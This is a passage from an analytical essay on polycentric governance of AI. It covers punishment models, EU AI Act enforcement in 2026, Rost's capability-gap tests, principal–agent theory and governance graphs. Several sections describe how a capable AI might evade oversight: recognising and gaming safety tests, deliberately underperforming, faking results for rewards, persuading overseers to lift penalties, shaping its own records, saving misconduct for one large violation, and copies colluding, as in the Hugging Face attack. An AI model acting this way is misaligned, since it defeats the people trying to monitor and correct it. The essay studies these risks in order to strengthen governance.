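Carlisle and Gruby list conditions under which they expect the advantages to appear. The authorities should work within general rules, have places to meet and learn from one another, answer to the people they serve, and have cheap ways to settle disputes. They should exist at several levels and together have power over the whole area of the problem. To show how this last condition can fail, they cite the 1961 article on metropolitan government, which observed that Pasadena was too small to control the causes of its smog. An authority whose powers end at its border has a similar problem with an AI model that runs on computers abroad.

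Carlisle and Gruby say they cannot tell which of these conditions are necessary and which are only helpful. They built their list for natural resources and make no claim about other settings.

In a later review, *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had linked such arrangements to both good and bad results. They also found that most studies had not examined how the arrangements change over time, so there is little evidence on why one that works today might stop working. They propose that researchers trace how results feed back into the way the authorities operate.

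Independent authorities may decay by recruiting from the same few companies, hiring the same evaluators and copying one another's rules, until they are separate only in name. Competition can also turn destructive. Carlisle and Gruby cite research on the Pearl River basin in China, where authorities competed so intensely for resources that the whole system became less effective and less able to adapt. Success is also a danger, because an authority that prevents violations for years will seem like a waste of money.

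### Local and global punishment in one model

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) includes this last kind of decay in its model. It compares one global institution that punishes free-riders with many local ones. The motivating case is climate agreements, where countries must share the cost of avoiding a disaster.

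In the main version, a population of 100 plays in groups of four. Each player starts with an endowment of 1 and chooses one of three strategies. A cooperator contributes 0.1 towards averting the disaster. A defector contributes nothing. A punisher contributes 0.1 and also pays a tax of 0.03 to support an institution that fines defectors 0.3 each. A group averts the disaster if at least three of its four players contribute. Otherwise, all four lose their endowments with probability r, which represents the risk as they perceive it.

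The table shows what a player can expect when r is 0.2. The last column applies if an institution exists to impose the fine.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from defecting with a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Without fines, a player gains by contributing only when exactly two others contribute, because one more contribution averts the disaster only in that case. Fines make contributing the better choice in every case. But a punisher earns 0.03 less than a cooperator in the same group, so everyone would rather someone else support the institution.

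An institution needs at least 25 per cent of players to be punishers who fund it. A global institution needs 25 punishers among the 100 players and fines every defector in the population. A local institution needs one punisher in a group of four and fines only the defectors in that group.

Each player compares itself with another chosen at random and is more likely to copy that player's strategy if it earns more on average. If it earns 0.1 more, the chance of copying it is about 62 per cent. Players also switch to a random strategy 1 per cent of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated how often the population would be in each possible mix of strategies over the long run, and used this to work out how often groups would avert the disaster.

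| Perceived risk | Global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

When risk is low, the global institution fails because its success leads punishers to stop funding it. Once there are 25 punishers, defectors do badly and soon disappear. The punishers still pay a tax for an institution that has nobody to fine, so they gradually copy the cooperators, who don't pay it. When fewer than 25 punishers remain, the institution can no longer fine anyone, and the defectors return.

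Local institutions do better over the long run because they do not depend on a single threshold and so keep working when support is low. With only 10 punishers in the population, a global institution fines nobody, but about 35 per cent of randomly formed groups contain at least one punisher and can fine their own defectors. With exactly 25 punishers, the global institution has the advantage because it covers everyone, while local ones cover about 69 per cent of groups.

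Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a polycentric approach is better than a single global institution. Their result supports the local institutions they modelled, but they compared only the two extremes. No larger institution backs the local ones in their model, so it does not test nesting. When players already take the risk seriously, the choice of institution hardly matters, because most groups avert the disaster without any punishment.

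Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. Punishers and defectors in the model are equals who can swap roles when the other role is doing well, but a governed AI system cannot become a regulator in this way. Institutions in the model are also assumed to recognise and fine every defector within their reach. If they caught a defector with probability p, the expected fine of 0.3 × p would exceed the 0.1 saved by defecting only if p were more than a third. An overseer that understands little of what the AI system does might not reach that detection rate.

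The model's most important assumption is that a group that fails harms only itself. Under that assumption, success in 97.6 per cent of groups is an excellent result. If one failure could harm everyone, all 25 groups would have to succeed, which would happen only 54 per cent of the time if failures were independent.

Scale is a problem too. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that local institutions work best with many small groups, but the few companies that develop the most capable AI models might all fit into one group. The local institution would then be the same as the global one.

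The decline in support applies best to AI oversight. Expert regulators are expensive, and a government can benefit from another government's inspections without paying for any.

### The authorities at the end of 2026

The European Union has put more of a sanction ladder into law than a voluntary scheme could provide. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which are used in many different products. The office can request documents, evaluate a model, demand corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model, and gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover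 or €15 million. The providers' duties began a year before these powers.

By early December, the request for information was the only one of these steps known to be in use. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked about safety and security, outside model evaluations, and monitoring after release. It did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

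Accounts of these requests differ. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". The title could matter because a company need not reply to a simple request about an AI system, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. A request about a general-purpose model must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

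Other bodies can act too, but their powers vary a good deal.

| Body | Main source of information | What it can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own records | Restrict, pause or withhold its systems | Paused training and tests, shelved a release |
| Outside evaluator invited by a developer | Access that the developer grants | Report what it finds | METR's report on the Hugging Face attack |
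| EU AI Office | Developer's documents, then its own evaluation | Demand corrections, restrict access, fine | Requests for information |
| People harmed by a system banned in the EU | Their own experience | Complain or go to court | Ban on AI-made intimate images began on 2 December |

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to evaluate models, but neither can regulate or fine developers. Illinois has a law on audits, and New York's RAISE Act covers the safety of advanced models. The White House's accord with developers is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks little more than its reputation. Developers' own safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because each company can change its framework.

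Of the bodies in this table, only the developer can directly suspend a running system. The others act on the company, which must then act on the system. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were proposing to require developers to build in a way to suspend or shut down models that pose severe risks. This would ensure that the mechanism exists, but the developer might still decide when to use it. Restricting sales of a model also doesn't stop the developer from running copies itself, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test.

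The European authorities overlap less than their number suggests because each, like the three fishing authorities, mostly oversees its own area. According to Mondaq, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, systems that a provider builds on its own model, and systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee other AI systems. If a small company builds an agent on another company's model and the agent does harm, the national authority is responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model. Each might reasonably think the fault lies in the part the other oversees. If the AI Office misjudges the model, no other European regulator has the legal duty to assess it.

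The new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent is closer to real overlap. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), national authorities and the AI Office both enforce it, and individuals can complain or go directly to court. A victim doesn't have to wait for a regulator with other priorities. On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps on their services that make such images. An app store can cut off a harmful app without its maker's help. But the Commission also runs the AI Office, so this second law adds another way to reach the violator without adding an independent authority.

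### Fines, delay and borrowed evidence

How well a fine of 3 per cent deters a company depends on how likely the company is to pay it. At the 36 per cent chance of punishment used in earlier examples, the expected fine is about 1.1 per cent of annual turnover, or four days' revenue. A company that gained more than this by skipping a safety test would still profit on average. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would be only about eleven days' revenue. The ceiling on fines is much more severe for small companies because it is never less than €15 million. This minimum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €50 million it is 30 per cent of turnover.

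Penalties do rise with the seriousness of the offence. The maximum for breaking the ban on intimate images is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. Restricting access to the European market could cost a large provider far more than either fine, and it would also incapacitate the model there. But a restriction would also hurt the model's users, so the AI Office may hesitate to impose one. The same difficulty weakens the top of the enforcement pyramid.

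Pressure from abroad may also lower the enforcement rate. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences. Researchers and campaign groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. After four months, there was no public sign that the Commission had used the new powers to fine a model provider. Investigations take longer than that, so the lack of a fine doesn't show that the AI Office is weak, but it gave companies little reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

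*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The restarts prevent a company from escaping a fine by delay, but the fine could arrive long after the company had replaced the model, too late to affect that model. The draft also lets companies see the case file only through outside advisers. That might stop a developer from learning exactly how the AI Office detects violations, but it also makes it harder for the company to defend itself.

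Most of these bodies rely on what the developer tells them or lets them see. Any regulator, evaluator or institute working from OpenAI's records would have been as slow as OpenAI to notice the attack on Hugging Face, even if it was legally independent. An AI Office evaluation of a model would be more independent than a request for documents, but it would only show how the model behaves in a test, not what thousands of agents are doing inside the company that week.

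The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary framework that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Act still applies to companies that refuse. But if the signatories describe their safety work in a common form and the others do not, the AI Office will find it easiest to check the companies that were most willing to cooperate.

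### Treating AI as a power to be balanced

All of these laws treat an AI system as something that a company makes or uses. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that this is a mistake, and that the law should recognise certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues begin their argument with the analogies that lawmakers use. They point out that the law treats AI as a product in one place, as infrastructure in another and as an online platform in a third, and they compare this to Bitcoin in the United States, which is taxed as property but which one regulator treats as a commodity. Each analogy for AI leaves something out. For example, rules borrowed from data protection help an individual who receives an unfair decision, but do little about a system that changes what a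 whole society reads and believes.

They say that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and control the flow of information with little human involvement, and so exercise power of their own. To see where AI upsets the existing balance among the actors, they sort power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people tell), authoritative and physical. They propose a federal, polycentric system, modelled on the separation of powers in a constitution, in which the four actors check one another.

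The claim is about what AI systems do, so it does not require them to be conscious or to be legal persons. A lawyer can likewise call a corporation an actor without thinking that it has feelings. Sunstein's moral objection to rights for AI therefore does not apply here either.

Other objections are harder to answer. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans has chosen the system, can replace it and keeps the profit. If the law treats the system as a separate power, the bank may find it easier to say that the system made the decision. The law treats corporations as actors partly so that people can sue them and collect damages from their assets, but an AI system usually has neither a legal identity nor assets. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues present their framework as a way to close this gap in responsibility, but calling the system an actor does not by itself create a party that can pay damages.

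It is also unclear who the fourth actor would be. A state has a government and a company has a board, but "AI" includes rival models from different companies, thousands of copies of each, and agents working for opposite sides in the same dispute. Sometimes they might act together, as the agents did in the Hugging Face attack. At other times, treating them as one power would be like treating all employees as one. A balance among the four actors would require a way to tell these cases apart.

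A balance of powers also requires each power to be able to resist the others. James Madison's defence of the American constitution relied on officials wanting to protect their own offices from encroachment. Giving AI systems a comparable ability to resist would conflict with the aim of being able to suspend them. If AI systems have no power to check the other three actors, the scheme is closer to ordinary regulation by those three than to a balance among four.

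The proposal also fits poorly with the tradition it draws on. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see the many overlapping legal regimes for AI as an incoherent patchwork, much as reformers saw the many governments of American cities. On the view that Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors defended in 1961, a data protection authority and a product safety authority can both have power over the same AI system without this being a fault in itself, and the overlap may be useful when one of them fails to act. It would be a fault if the authorities had no means to share evidence or settle conflicts between them, but lawmakers could provide those means without deciding whether AI is an actor.

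## Whether governance theory survives a large capability gap

Courts and regulators can control powerful organisations partly because they can follow what those organisations do. A judge may know far less chemistry than a drug company, but she can understand an expert's explanation. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government depend on this rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern, which he calls cognitive comparability. He thinks scholars have left the assumption unexamined because it has always held. If he is right, even a correct copy of an arrangement that worked for Valencian farmers could fail against a far more capable AI system.

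### Six tests for an AI that governs

Rost's main case is an AI that governs people, the reverse of the arrangement considered so far. He imagines a system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited area, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or replace the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and rejects any arrangement that fails even one.

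| Test | Question | Result for the AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the people it governs assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Fails, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
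| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions effectively? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the wider system cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Four of these failures are structural, meaning they persist no matter how anyone builds the system. Rost thinks institutional design can address two of them. The first is that a single ruler is a single point of failure. Several AI systems that check one another might make the arrangement more resilient. The second is that subsidiarity fails because the ruler's powers tend to grow. Legislatures that see it succeed give it more tasks, and in a crisis it may exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards because it did well. An independent body that enforces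 a written mandate could slow this growth.

He thinks the other two structural failures need new theory. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he holds that power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for its use. Secrecy can prevent this, but it can be fixed. American courts use a sentencing tool called COMPAS whose formula is a trade secret, but if the owner published it, anyone with statistical training could examine it. Publishing an AI's reasoning would not help if it included steps that no human could follow. The non-domination test comes from Philip Pettit, who regards people as unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that holds the power, but here the power comes from the capability gap, which no reform removes.

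Rost also argues that a large capability gap makes separate checks fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. Faced with a far more capable agent, the legislators might not understand its records, be able to judge its answers, or know whether it had evaded a sanction. Each check depends on their ability to evaluate the agent independently. Buying monitors from different makers cannot fix this common-cause failure, because every overseer is still far less capable than the agent.

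The chance of punishment is the product of the rates of coverage, detection and enforcement. If all three are 0.9, the chance is 73 per cent. Halving the detection rate alone lowers it to 36 per cent, but halving all three lowers it to 9 per cent.

Rost calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to sustain the checks, so it is true by definition that the checks fail when the gap is radical. His claim that several checks fail for the same reason has more substance. He supports it by reasoning about what each check requires, but he doesn't estimate how large the gap must be for the checks to fail.

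### When the AI is the governed party

These failures apply unevenly to an AI that people govern. The legitimacy failure applies least, because a ruler owes its reasons to everyone it rules, while an overseer only has to recognise violations, just as a club chess player who can't follow a grandmaster's plan can still see an illegal move. Incomprehensible reasoning therefore harms oversight less than legitimacy when rules concern visible acts, but it seriously harms oversight when a rule concerns motives or distant consequences, such as a ban on advice that secretly serves the system's own aims.

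Accountability applies almost unchanged. Seeing what the agent does corresponds to coverage, judging its answers to detection, and imposing consequences to enforcement. Rost's objection therefore concerns all three factors in the formula.

Rost's argument about corrigibility also applies here, but it is weaker. He considers three reasons why a far more capable system might accept correction. It might want to, which assumes that someone has already worked out how to give it suitable aims. Its design might make resistance impossible, which nobody has demonstrated at that level of capability. Or it might be unable to resist, which he says contradicts the premise that it is so capable. But a governed system can be far better than its overseers at chemistry or programming and still lack the access it would need to prevent a shutdown. Many governed systems, unlike an AI ruler, do not need wide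 access to do their jobs. Rost also does not rule out that a capable system would accept correction because keeping people's trust served its purposes.

In Pettit's account, domination depends on what a party could do, whatever its official position. If a governed AI could evade its overseers at will, people would be in its power even if it were legally a tool. That domination would be a result of failed oversight, not a separate reason to expect oversight to fail.

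An agent's permissions can grow in much the same way as a ruler's mandate. An operator that sees an agent handle email well may give it access to the calendar, then to payments and then to the servers. Each step may be reasonable, but together they remove most of what kept the agent from doing serious harm. The objection about a single point of failure mostly doesn't apply to a polycentric arrangement, which has several overseers by design. Rost himself cites Elinor Ostrom's work as the alternative to concentrated authority.

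### Scores for existing arrangements

In a follow-up paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied the same tests to existing arrangements. He chose six that differed in level of government, kind of AI, institutional design and subject. He asked one question per test about each, and used written criteria to rate the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table lists the cases from the smallest capability gap to the largest, except for nuclear inspection, which he included because people often propose it as a model for AI.

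| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
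| International nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Without nuclear inspection, the number of strained or failing scores runs 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 as the capability gap grows. Rost interprets this trend cautiously. Most of it comes from the company commitments, which are also the weakest institution in the sample. Medical AI has the best scores and a regulator with the legal power to recall products. Institutional maturity fits the scores about as well as the capability gap does, so they can't show that capability causes the strain.

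Rost also suggests that legitimacy and non-domination weaken first because they require people to understand the system, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding it. The evidence for this is thin. The two are each strained or failing in four of the five AI cases, compared with three for accountability and resilience, so a single changed rating could remove the difference. Legitimacy and non-domination are already strained for sentencing tools, but a capability gap can't explain this, because COMPAS predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers do. Rost assigned all 36 ratings himself using a framework he had designed, and wants independent raters to repeat the exercise. His EU ratings also predate the EU's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

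The paper's account of why overseers fail to see things is more useful here. Disclosure solves the problem when the information is a trade secret. It only partly helps a regulator that has to follow more than 1,250 medical devices, because it can review any one of them but not all. Disclosure may not help at all with a system that recognises tests and changes its behaviour. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. Even an evaluator with full access to such a model's internals and training records might not know how it would behave in use.

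From this he hypothesizes, but has not yet tested, that disclosure stops working when the governed party adapts to it, however capable that party is. If he is right, a very powerful climate model would remain easy to govern, while a less capable system that responded strategically to its overseers would not. A single measure of general capability would then be a poor guide to when oversight fails.

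### Equality in Hobbes, Hume and economics

Political philosophers have long connected government with equality. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people are so nearly equal in body and mind that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plot or by joining with others. Nobody is strong enough to feel safe alone, so everyone has a reason to accept a common authority.

David Hume considered what would happen without that equality. In a passage that *Hume on Resentment* discusses, he imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought humans' dealings with them could not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality". The creatures' only protection would be human kindness.

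Humans are the stronger party in Hume's example, but they would be the weaker one beside a sufficiently capable AI. Hume's example depends on the creatures being unable to resist, however, and people who control a system's electricity have power over it even if it can outthink them. They lose that advantage if the system can use its greater intelligence to gain power, for instance by persuading a technician to give it another source of electricity. Having many overseers is attractive because it applies Hobbes's remedy of joining with others. But AI systems can join together too, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

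The nearest equivalent in economics is principal–agent theory, which studies how a principal can delegate work to an agent who has different aims and knows things the principal doesn't. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to AI agents that delegate tasks to other AI agents. The supervising agent can't see everything the others have read, all of their reasoning, or how their parameters produce their decisions.

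Rauba and colleagues explain the standard remedy with a simplified example of a gold mine whose owner can't see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one-third to two-thirds, and without a find the mine yields $500. If his pay doesn't depend on results, the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner pays him the minimum, here nothing, and earns $1,000 on average. With a $100 bonus for each find, the miner works hard and the owner's average earnings rise to about $1,433.

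The owner in this example can't observe effort but can recognise gold. Suppose instead that the miner can make ordinary rock look like a find until he has collected his bonus. He then does no work and gets 100 dollars every time. This leaves the owner with 900, less than with no bonus. Rewarding results can therefore do harm when the agent can fake them, and a more capable AI system is likely to be better at making poor work look good.

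### Weak principals and able agents

Weaker principals often constrain abler agents. Legislatures give orders to armies that could overthrow them, and shareholders dismiss managers who know the business far better than they do. The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator, who held almost unlimited power for up to six months. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once.

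These agents are people who need other people's cooperation. A general can't seize power unless his officers obey him, and a manager needs employees, lenders and perhaps another job later. Suppose a coup requires 20 commanders, and each independently joins with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that all 20 join is about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model held those posts and always made the same choice, the chance would be 90 per cent. Rost similarly attributes Cincinnatus's restraint to his limited advantage over other Romans and to his living among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't.

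The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on principals and agents has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still predict only modest losses for the principal. He doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing less capable ministers. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why.

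For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched at length for models that fit the AI case and talked to economists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They don't describe the search in detail, so they may have missed others. They also report that the vast majority of models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Such models can't show that a cleverer agent is safe, because they exclude the danger that it will do something the principal didn't foresee.

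Hanson replied that principals in ordinary life also overlook possible actions, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused large losses. This is a fair point about human agents, but it is less convincing about a system that can find many more courses of action than its principal. Carlier and Davidson don't claim that economics predicts disaster either. They found that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions, and that the results of models in which the principal is unaware of some actions mostly reflect what the modeller assumed.

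Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, objects that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals stopping AI agents from abusing their power. The young monarch is safe with clever ministers if other ministers, courts or soldiers will protect him. Without them he may not be, and Carlier and Davidson note that protectors have killed kings. The polycentric arrangement is supposed to provide this protection, so a theory that assumes the protection exists can't show that the arrangement would provide it.

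Carlier and Davidson answer part of this objection by arguing that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. Stopping would limit the danger only if people noticed the enforcement failure in time and could still manage without the systems.

### Checking and doing

A weaker overseer can also succeed if checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone who can multiply can check that 89 and 97 are right. In such cases the overseer doesn't need to know how the system found the answer.

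Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and look for traces of nuclear material without being able to design a bomb. Rost argues that this advantage doesn't carry over to checking what an AI system can do, because a test can show that the system has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The problem is worse if the system deliberately does badly on the test. Inspectors could still check physical facts, such as whether a computer is running or has a network connection. These checks don't require great intelligence, but they reveal little about what the computer is working on.

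Checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. A programmer who wants to hide a flaw needs only one place to hide it, while a reviewer has to examine the whole program. The only complete check on advice about a country's energy supply for the next twenty years may be to wait twenty years. A system that wants to avoid scrutiny could also choose a method whose results are hard to check. An overseer can prevent this by accepting only work in an easily checked form, such as a mathematical proof or a short program. But the overseer must then reject any good solution that the system can't put in that form, and those may be the solutions that made a more capable system worth using. The advantage of checking therefore has to be measured for each task, and it differed widely even among the four oversight games of Engels and colleagues.

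### Verifying the rules instead of the agents

Pierucci and colleagues try to avoid having to understand agents at all. They claim that a governance graph is no harder to verify when there are more agents or when the agents' internal workings are more complex.

Inspecting N agents requires checking each agent and each of the N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the work grows roughly with the square of N. The graph stays the same size as agents are added, and each new agent adds only one standing to track.

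A graph with four standings has up to 16 moves, counting those that leave an agent where it is. If each move has four settings (trigger, penalty, cooldown and recovery conditions), the designer has up to 64 settings to verify.

| Number of agents | Checks on agents and pairs | Settings in the graph plus standings to track |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 69 |
| 12 | 78 | 76 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 164 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,064 |

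By this count, the graph takes less work once there are 12 or more agents. The comparison is rough because checking a pair of language models is much harder than checking a cooldown, but that difference strengthens the case for preferring rules to individual inspection when there are many agents.

The agents' ability may still matter. Pierucci and colleagues list three things to verify: the standings cover all the relevant kinds of behaviour, each move between standings happens reliably when triggered, and penalties exceed the gains from violations. All three depend on the agents, and the third depends specifically on what they can gain, as the discussion of deterrence showed.

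Verifying a trigger shows that signals lead to penalties, but violations must also produce signals. Suppose 99 per cent of signals lead to a penalty. A clumsy agent that produces a signal in 90 per cent of its violations is penalised for 89 per cent of them, while a more capable agent that produces a signal in only 10 per cent is penalised for about 10 per cent. The graph is the same for both agents and would pass the same verification. Pierucci and colleagues accept that more capable agents can learn to deceive weaker ones, and they leave the search for loopholes in the graph to future research.

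A complete list of relevant behaviour is just as hard to guarantee. Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes using research on such contracts to understand how AI systems come to depart from their designers' aims. A governance graph is incomplete in the same way if an agent finds a harmful act that the graph's designer never considered. The designer can add rules and standings afterwards, but going from four standings to eight raises the number of settings from 64 to 256. Pierucci and colleagues removed the term that grew with the square of the number of agents, but the number of settings still grows with the square of the number of standings, and more inventive agents may require more standings.

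Listing what is allowed may work better than listing what is forbidden. The US medical device regulator uses a version of this approach for AI products that change after approval. The maker specifies permitted changes in advance, and any other change may need a new review. A list of permitted acts can be complete even if nobody can list every harmful one, and a gate that checks each action can enforce the list. But an agent may still combine permitted acts into something harmful. Rost also expects the approach to fail once a system can exploit the boundaries its overseers set.

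### Different kinds of gap

A system may be thousands of times faster than its overseers but no better at planning, or know far more medicine but be bad at persuading people. These gaps affect different parts of the governance arrangement first.

| The system is much better at | What probably fails first | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| Acting quickly | Enforcement by people | Automatic limits |
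| Knowing a subject | Recognising harmful decisions | Rules about visible acts |
| Persuading | Decisions to impose or keep a penalty | Rules that no one person can waive |
| Planning ahead | Graduated sanctions | Limits on what it can do at any one time |

A gap in speed is the easiest to deal with. If a system acts 50 times faster than a person can review its actions, one reviewer covers only 2 per cent of them, and several authorities would agree on a response far too late. But a monitor can be fast without being clever, and an operator can always slow the system down, though this makes it less useful.

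A gap in knowledge first affects rules that require judgement. An overseer may see every line of a proposed drug design without realising that the drug is poisonous. Specialist authorities can help, as can a chain in which each model knows only a little more than the one checking it. But overseers may ask the system itself to explain what they don't understand, and it can easily persuade them that a wrong answer is right. In the experiments of Recchia and colleagues, people who checked a model's answers became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

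An AI system can persuade overseers to reverse an enforcement decision even after they have recognised the violation. Having several authorities helps if all of them must agree to lift a suspension. If any one of them can lift it, the system can appeal to the most gullible, much as a developer can seek out the most lenient regulator. Even a unanimity rule gives limited protection against an argument that exploits a weakness most people have. Overseers can reduce the risk by judging records of the system's actions without talking to it, but if the system writes those records, it can include its arguments in them.

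Superior planning most weakens penalties that rise with repetition, because it lets a system save its misconduct for one large violation. Adding more levels of penalty would not help. Before that violation, the system's good record could earn it wider permissions or a place in an oversight chain, supervising the next model.

When the capability gap is small, overseers can still judge most of the system's decisions, and experience with human institutions is a reasonable guide. With a larger gap, they can no longer judge the decisions but can still see when rules are broken, so oversight depends on how much of the possible harm the rules cover. If the gap grows until the system can control what its overseers see, they can't tell a clean record from one that hides violations, so they have no reliable basis for warnings or fines. Restrictions on the system's access can still work, because they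 don't require anyone to recognise a violation, but only if the system can't find a way round them.

Operators can measure the gaps in speed, knowledge and persuasiveness by timing a system's actions, giving it exams and having it try to persuade volunteers. The gap in planning is harder to measure, because a system that plans well enough may see a reason to appear short-sighted during the test. Overseers are therefore most likely to underestimate the planning gap, which does the most damage to graduated sanctions.
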